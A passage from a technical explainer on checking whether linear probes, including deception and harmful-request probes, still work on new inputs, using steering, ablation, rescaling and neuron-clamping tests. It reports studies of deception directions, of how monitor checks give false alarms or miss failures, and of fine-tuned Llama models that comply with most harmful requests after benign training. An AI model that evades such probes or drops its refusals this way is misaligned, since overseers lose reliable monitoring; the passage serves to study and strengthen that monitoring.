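An unusual pattern is an even weaker sign that a probe has failed. In the original experiment, middle-layer probes mostly kept tracking the correct answer on Bob's prompts, which the detector was built to flag. Most of those alarms would therefore have been false as warnings about the middle-layer probes, though many would have been useful as warnings about the model's answers.

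## False alarms and missed failures

A probe's score depends only on the activation it reads, while a steering effect also depends on how far steering moves that activation and how later layers process it. The effect can weaken while the probe keeps working, as on AI Liar, where deception directions lost nearly all their effect but the probes stayed almost perfect. Steering can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to what the probe reads, so the effect can persist when the probe fails. Testers can look for signs of most of these causes, and some of the follow-up tests need no labels.

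### Answers with little room to change

Probabilities have little room to change near certainty, and stronger steering can also lower the probability of the answer it favours. In a simplified model of steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words related to the concept first become more probable as steering strength increases, then peak and decline as probability shifts to the few words that the direction favours most. The peak comes at a different strength for each prompt. They saw the same rise and fall in real language models of many sizes.

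A made-up example shows how this produces a false alarm. Suppose each unit of push raises the logit of "TRUE" by 1, lowers that of "FALSE" by 1 and raises that of a third word, "truth", by 2. "TRUE" starts at 0 and "FALSE" at 2. The two sets differ only in that "truth" starts at −4 on familiar prompts and −2 on new ones.

| Strength | P(TRUE), familiar | P(TRUE), new | Log-odds of TRUE over FALSE, both sets |
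|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 4 |

At strength 2, the push raises the log-odds of "TRUE" by 4 on both familiar and new prompts. The probability rises by 0.67 on familiar prompts but only 0.35 on new ones, so a tester who measured probabilities would wrongly think that half the effect had disappeared.

Log-odds can also fall when steering is too strong. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models towards concepts such as Paris and measured the log-probability of words about the target minus that of words about a control, such as Tokyo. The difference peaked at low to intermediate strengths, then fell as stronger steering degraded the output. The follow-up test is therefore a finer sweep over many small strengths on both sets of inputs. If the log-odds rise equally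 fast near zero and the curves separate only at higher strengths, the original strength was probably too high for the new inputs. If the curve for the new inputs is flatter from the start, the drop needs another explanation.

### Longer activations

A fixed push has less effect on longer activations, so the tester can make the push a fixed fraction α of each activation's length ‖h‖. This replaces h with h + α‖h‖u, where u is the direction scaled to length one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses this formula because a strength negligible at one layer can be overwhelming at another.

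Skipping the correction can create a false finding. When Wu and colleagues used raw pushes on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, steering seemed to work better in larger models. But the same nominal push was 12% of the activation's length in one model and 27% in another, with no clear relation to size. After they rescaled the pushes and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, no significant trend remained, although the data still allowed a moderate one. Changing only the outcome measure, or only the way of choosing the layer and strength, also removed the trend. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show how much activation length varies between familiar and new inputs to one model.

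Activation length also varies between tokens of the same input. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) notes that adding a fixed vector leaves tokens with different concept scores, depending on how long their activations were and how closely they already aligned with the direction.

If a rescaled push has the same effect on both sets, length explains the drop and the probe may be fine. A tester with labels can cross-check this using the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which divides the change in log-odds by the natural gap between the classes. When the extra length comes from something unrelated to the concept, the model's rescaling shrinks the push and the natural gap by about the same proportion, so the raw change in log-odds falls but the NIE should stay about the same.

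### Later layers that undo a removal

Models partly compensate for ablations. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for single attention heads, on text from across the model's training data. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied between heads.

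Some of this repair needs no backup mechanism. Removing a component shortens the activation, so when the next layer rescales it to the standard length, everything that remains gets larger. If the component made up half the activation's length, the remainder is 87% as long as the original, and rescaling enlarges it by 15%. Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier layers wrote, because the ablation leaves them less to cancel.

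Suppose removing a truth direction would lower the log-odds of "TRUE" by 2 if later layers did not compensate. If those layers restore 0.5 on familiar inputs and 1.5 on new ones, the measured effect falls from 1.5 on familiar inputs to 0.5 on new ones, even though the model relied on the direction equally in both cases.

Removing the direction at every layer from the probe's layer onwards prevents later layers from writing the concept back along it. If the effect on new inputs then matches the effect of the same treatment on familiar ones, this rewriting probably caused the drop. A quicker check is to remove the direction at one layer and measure the component along it in later layers. If the component reappears, those layers have rewritten it.

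Removing a direction at every layer doesn't stop the model from using a copy of the information along another direction, which is probably why Munigety's model could still name the right person after losing fifteen features. It also deletes whatever else the direction carries in other layers, so as a control, the tester should remove an unrelated concept's direction in the same way.

The size of the removal may also differ between the two sets. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each deletion as a dose that depends on the value that replaces the component and can push activations outside their natural range. If new inputs vary only half as much along the direction, removing it moves them half as far, so the effect should be smaller. Reporting the average distance moved on each set shows this difference.

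### A changed route from the concept to the answer

Sometimes a model still represents a concept that no longer determines its answers. In one example, from *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Qwen model on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions. Before this training, these versions refused every harmful request in a benchmark. Afterward, one of the Llama versions complied with 59.6% of those requests.

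Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what had changed. This method applies the model's output step to activations from earlier layers to see which words they would make most likely. After the extra training, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it.

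They also copied activations from the refusing model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the refusing model's preference for refusal words. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because only the output step comes after the final layer. Copying at earlier layers restored less, which is more useful to know because it suggests that much of the damage was late in the network.

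Refusal was also easy to restore. Training the model on ten refusals brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0%, and starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut it from 59.6% to 2.1%. The second result is weaker evidence that the model still detected harmful requests, because a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal anyway.

In this study the model changed rather than the inputs, and the evidence that the refusal signal survived comes from the logit lens rather than a probe. Still, it shows how a false alarm could arise. A probe for harmful requests might have kept working after the extra training, while steering that used to produce refusals might have become too weak to overcome the stronger pull towards compliance. An unusual prompt could conceivably have a similar effect without changing the model's weights.

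In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) calculated how often the logit lens already gives the right answer at each layer. Across 24 concepts, the highest rate at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, the information was present in a form that the output step couldn't yet use. A nonlinear probe could recover most answers in all five of Billa's main tasks, but the logit lens recovered none and steering had no effect.

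Billa split the prompts by whether Gemma answered correctly. Depending on the task, the logit lens was right on 47% to 95% of the prompts Gemma got right, and on at most 17% of those it got wrong. Steering could therefore have a weaker effect on new inputs that are harder for the model, even if the concept is still readable. But Billa's probe was nonlinear, so a linear probe might also lose some accuracy on such inputs.

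To distinguish a changed route from a failed probe, the tester has to label some new inputs. The first use of the labels is to measure the old probe's AUROC, which answers the main question directly. The second is to refit the direction on the new inputs and steer along it:

- If the old probe is still accurate and neither direction steers well, the model probably reaches its answer by another route, and the alarm was false.
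- If the old probe is inaccurate and the new direction steers well, the model probably still uses the concept but represents it along a different direction. The alarm was correct, and the new direction is a good starting point for a new probe.
- If the old probe is accurate and only the new direction steers well, the probe reads something that still accompanies the concept but no longer drives the answer. It works for now, but the tester should check it more often.

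Braun (2025) found in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that about 150 pairs of examples were enough to get a stable direction for most of the 36 behaviours tested. When a direction is refitted on far fewer pairs, a strong effect is informative but a weak one isn't.

### How much effects vary without any shift

All of these explanations apply only if the drop is real. The effect of steering varies so much, even on familiar inputs, that two samples can differ for trivial reasons. In 2024, Tan and colleagues steered a Llama-2 and a Qwen-1.5 model on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about personality, opinions and safety-related behaviour. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the inputs, even though the questions were of the same kind as those used to compute the direction.

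Part of this variation came from the answer format. In some datasets, the models were easier to steer towards the intended behaviour when it was labelled "A", and in others when it was labelled "B". They were also generally easier to steer towards it when it was labelled "Yes" instead of "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, so this was not a simple flaw in the direction. The difference was in how far steering moved the answers, which is separate from any preference for a letter in the unsteered answers. If "Yes" is the intended answer more often in the new inputs than in the old ones, the average effect can change even if the concept hasn't. Asking every question twice, with the options swapped, removes this cause.

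Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer under the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effects were weaker on average, particularly for Qwen. They also transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, but this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and transfer success). Steering can therefore weaken when the model shows a behaviour more or less often, but neither change shows whether a probe for that behaviour still works.

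Braun and colleagues studied what makes steering reliable, using Llama-2-7B and 36 of these datasets. They identified two predictors, which the thesis examines in more detail. One is agreement, or how closely each training pair's activation difference aligns with the average difference. The other is separation, the distance between the two classes along the steering direction divided by the spread within each class. On datasets with more agreement and separation, steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way.

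The second predictor, separation, matters for the causal check because it is almost the same as probe accuracy. If each class follows a bell curve of the same width, a separation of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a separation of 2 to 0.92. So across 36 behaviours, steering worked best where a difference-in-means probe would also work best. This is some of the better evidence for the check's central assumption, that causal effect and accuracy are correlated.

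The pattern holds between behaviours on familiar inputs, whereas the check compares one behaviour before and after a shift. In Bajwa and Poesio's two deception sets, the order was reversed. Part of the pattern may also come from vector length. When the pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel, so the average vector is shorter and the push is weaker. Length is a less obvious explanation for the inputs that moved the wrong way, because making a push longer doesn't normally reverse it.

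A tester can measure both predictors, agreement and separation, on familiar data before deploying the check. If either is low, the effect will be erratic from the start, and a later drop in it will be only weak evidence that the probe has failed.

### When the concept stops reaching the direction

Adding a vector along a probe's direction tests whether that direction affects the model's answer. It doesn't test whether inputs with different labels differ along the direction, which the probe depends on. Suppose true and false statements in a new language have the same average component along the truth direction. The probe can't distinguish them. But if the later layers still respond to that component, increasing it still makes the model answer "TRUE", so the check passes even though the probe has failed completely.

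Removing the direction is a better test here. If the new statements hardly differ along it, removing it hardly changes the model's answers, and the tester sees the effect drop. But removal can also miss the failure when the new statements differ along the direction for an unrelated reason that still influences the answer.

Pairing statements with their negations can partly replace labels when testing truth probes. Exactly one of "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia" is true, so a working probe should give one a high score and the other a low score, and the tester doesn't need to know which is which. The early-layer city probe would have failed this test, since it gave low scores to false statements and also to their true negations. A probe that scored false statements high and true ones low would pass, so the tester still needs a few labels.

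### Pushes that are too strong

A strong push can hide a loss of sensitivity, as it probably did for the high-stakes direction. The tester can detect this with the same finer sweep that exposes false alarms, by finding the strength that changes the model's answer on half the inputs in each set and comparing the two. If this strength rises from 0.4 class gaps to 1.2, the model has become much less sensitive to the direction, even though a push of 2 class gaps changes nearly every answer in both sets. The rise is a warning sign missed at the original strength, provided the tester knows the model hasn't just become more confident and rescaling by length makes no difference.

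A second check is to remove the direction, which changes activations only by amounts that occur naturally. If removing it at every layer no longer has an effect but adding it still does, the added vector was probably too large.

### Waking a dormant pathway

A push of moderate size can also produce the expected answer through parts of the network that natural inputs never activate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct a small example. An activation has four coordinates, x₁ to x₄, which feed three units, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

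- unit 1: 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: x₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The network answers "A" if the total output is above zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
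| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the push | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the push | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The push works on both class-B inputs. On the first, it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so this success isn't evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. On the second, it works through unit 1, as a natural class-A input does.

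Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the altered activation back onto the region between natural class-A activations. In the example, this moves the first input to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural class-A activations, where every unit is inactive and the network answers B again. But the second input moves to the same point, so the projection also cancels the success that used the ordinary route. Projection can therefore reject a genuine effect, at least when a class consists of separate clusters.

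Even swapping components between natural inputs can create unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, with one at its right edge and another at its top edge. Combining the first coordinate of the right-edge point with the second coordinate of the top-edge point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate is natural by itself. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference in means, moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution. In a synthetic task, interventions that moved activations further from that distribution also transferred worse to new classes, and the distance explained 73% of the variation in transfer.

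Confirming that a push is harmless on familiar inputs doesn't show that it is harmless on new ones, because some of its consequences appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same push gives answer A in one context and an unintended third answer, C, in another.

### Detecting successes by the wrong mechanism

Grant and colleagues did not settle how to tell harmless departures from harmful ones. In a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such cases themselves. They added hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit switched on only when its input exceeded the highest value on any benchmark prompt, so the models behaved normally until an intervention pushed the later layers out of their usual range.

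The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after a noun and "he" or "she" after a person. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 set-ups, including difference-in-means pushes of up to five times the gap between the classes. They then switched off the planted pathways. If a successful intervention's answer flipped back, the intervention had worked by the wrong mechanism.

An altered activation's distance from natural ones did not work as a warning sign. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting wrong-mechanism successes, worse than guessing, because those successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the answer, whereas genuine successes often required larger ones.

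Their own test looks at the later layers instead:

1. Run the model on natural inputs and record the range of each later neuron for each answer.
2. Repeat the intervention, but hold every later neuron within its natural range for the answer that the intervention produced.
3. Measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears, as a share of the typical preference on natural inputs.

The test requires no labels. When the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their natural ranges, the test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that first moved the later activations towards similar natural ones raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it was still at chance on pronouns in Qwen.

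Results were more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons by more than the size of a typical preference. For difference-in-means pushes, the highest figure was 0.2%. In the planted models, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations. Dormant pathways that rely on out-of-range neurons therefore seem rare on these simple grammatical tasks, but those that rely only on unusual combinations could be common and go undetected. Neither result covers distribution shift, which may change the natural ranges themselves.

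If the effect of steering or ablating persists suspiciously well on new inputs, the clamping test can check it. The tester records the activation ranges of later neurons on natural new inputs, then repeats the intervention while holding those neurons within their ranges. If most of the effect disappears, the original effect is poor evidence that the probe still works. The result is only approximate, because clamping neurons can trigger compensation in still later layers.

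Liu and Chen also used an optimiser to search for directions that would change the answer in models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways involved out-of-range neurons, 81 to 100% of these directions' successes relied mainly on the planted pathway. An optimiser that searches only for an effect will use any pathway that produces it. A tester who refits a direction on new inputs should therefore fit it to the labels, by difference in means or logistic regression, and only then test how well it steers.

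### Moving a correlated concept

The remaining cause of missed failures is that the direction can represent a different concept that accompanies the intended one in the training data, such as the likely-text direction that made false Spanish statements look true. If new inputs break the link between the two concepts but the model still uses the other concept in the same way, steering has the same effect while the probe's accuracy falls. Rescaling, finer sweeps and clamping will not detect this, because the activations are not unnatural and the push does change something the model uses.

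Comparing a direction with controls doesn't solve this either. Wu and colleagues required a concept's direction to favour the concept's words over a control's, the control's direction to favour the control's words, and random directions to favour neither. These tests show that an effect is specific to a direction, but a direction for likely text would pass them too.

A small labelled set of inputs where only one of the two concepts is present, such as true but unlikely statements and false but likely ones, can help. The tester can measure the old probe's AUROC on this set and refit the direction there. If the refitted direction has a low cosine similarity with the old one and steers differently, the old direction probably represented a different concept. Building this set requires a guess about the other concept. Without one, the tester can still check whether accuracy has fallen on a random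 sample of labelled new inputs, provided that only one of the concepts is present in enough of them.

### Choosing among the follow-up tests

If the effect is weaker on new inputs, it makes sense to start with the tests that need no labels: log-odds, rescaling by length, a finer sweep, and removal at every layer. The tester should run each one on the familiar inputs too, since a change that raises the effect on both sets doesn't explain the difference between them. The tester should also choose the tests in advance, for the same reason that the steering settings are chosen in advance.

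Steering may have less effect on new inputs because their activation vectors are longer, but the probe may also fail to separate the classes on those same inputs. Rescaling the push would restore the effect whether or not the probe still separates them, so the tester still needs some labels for the new inputs.
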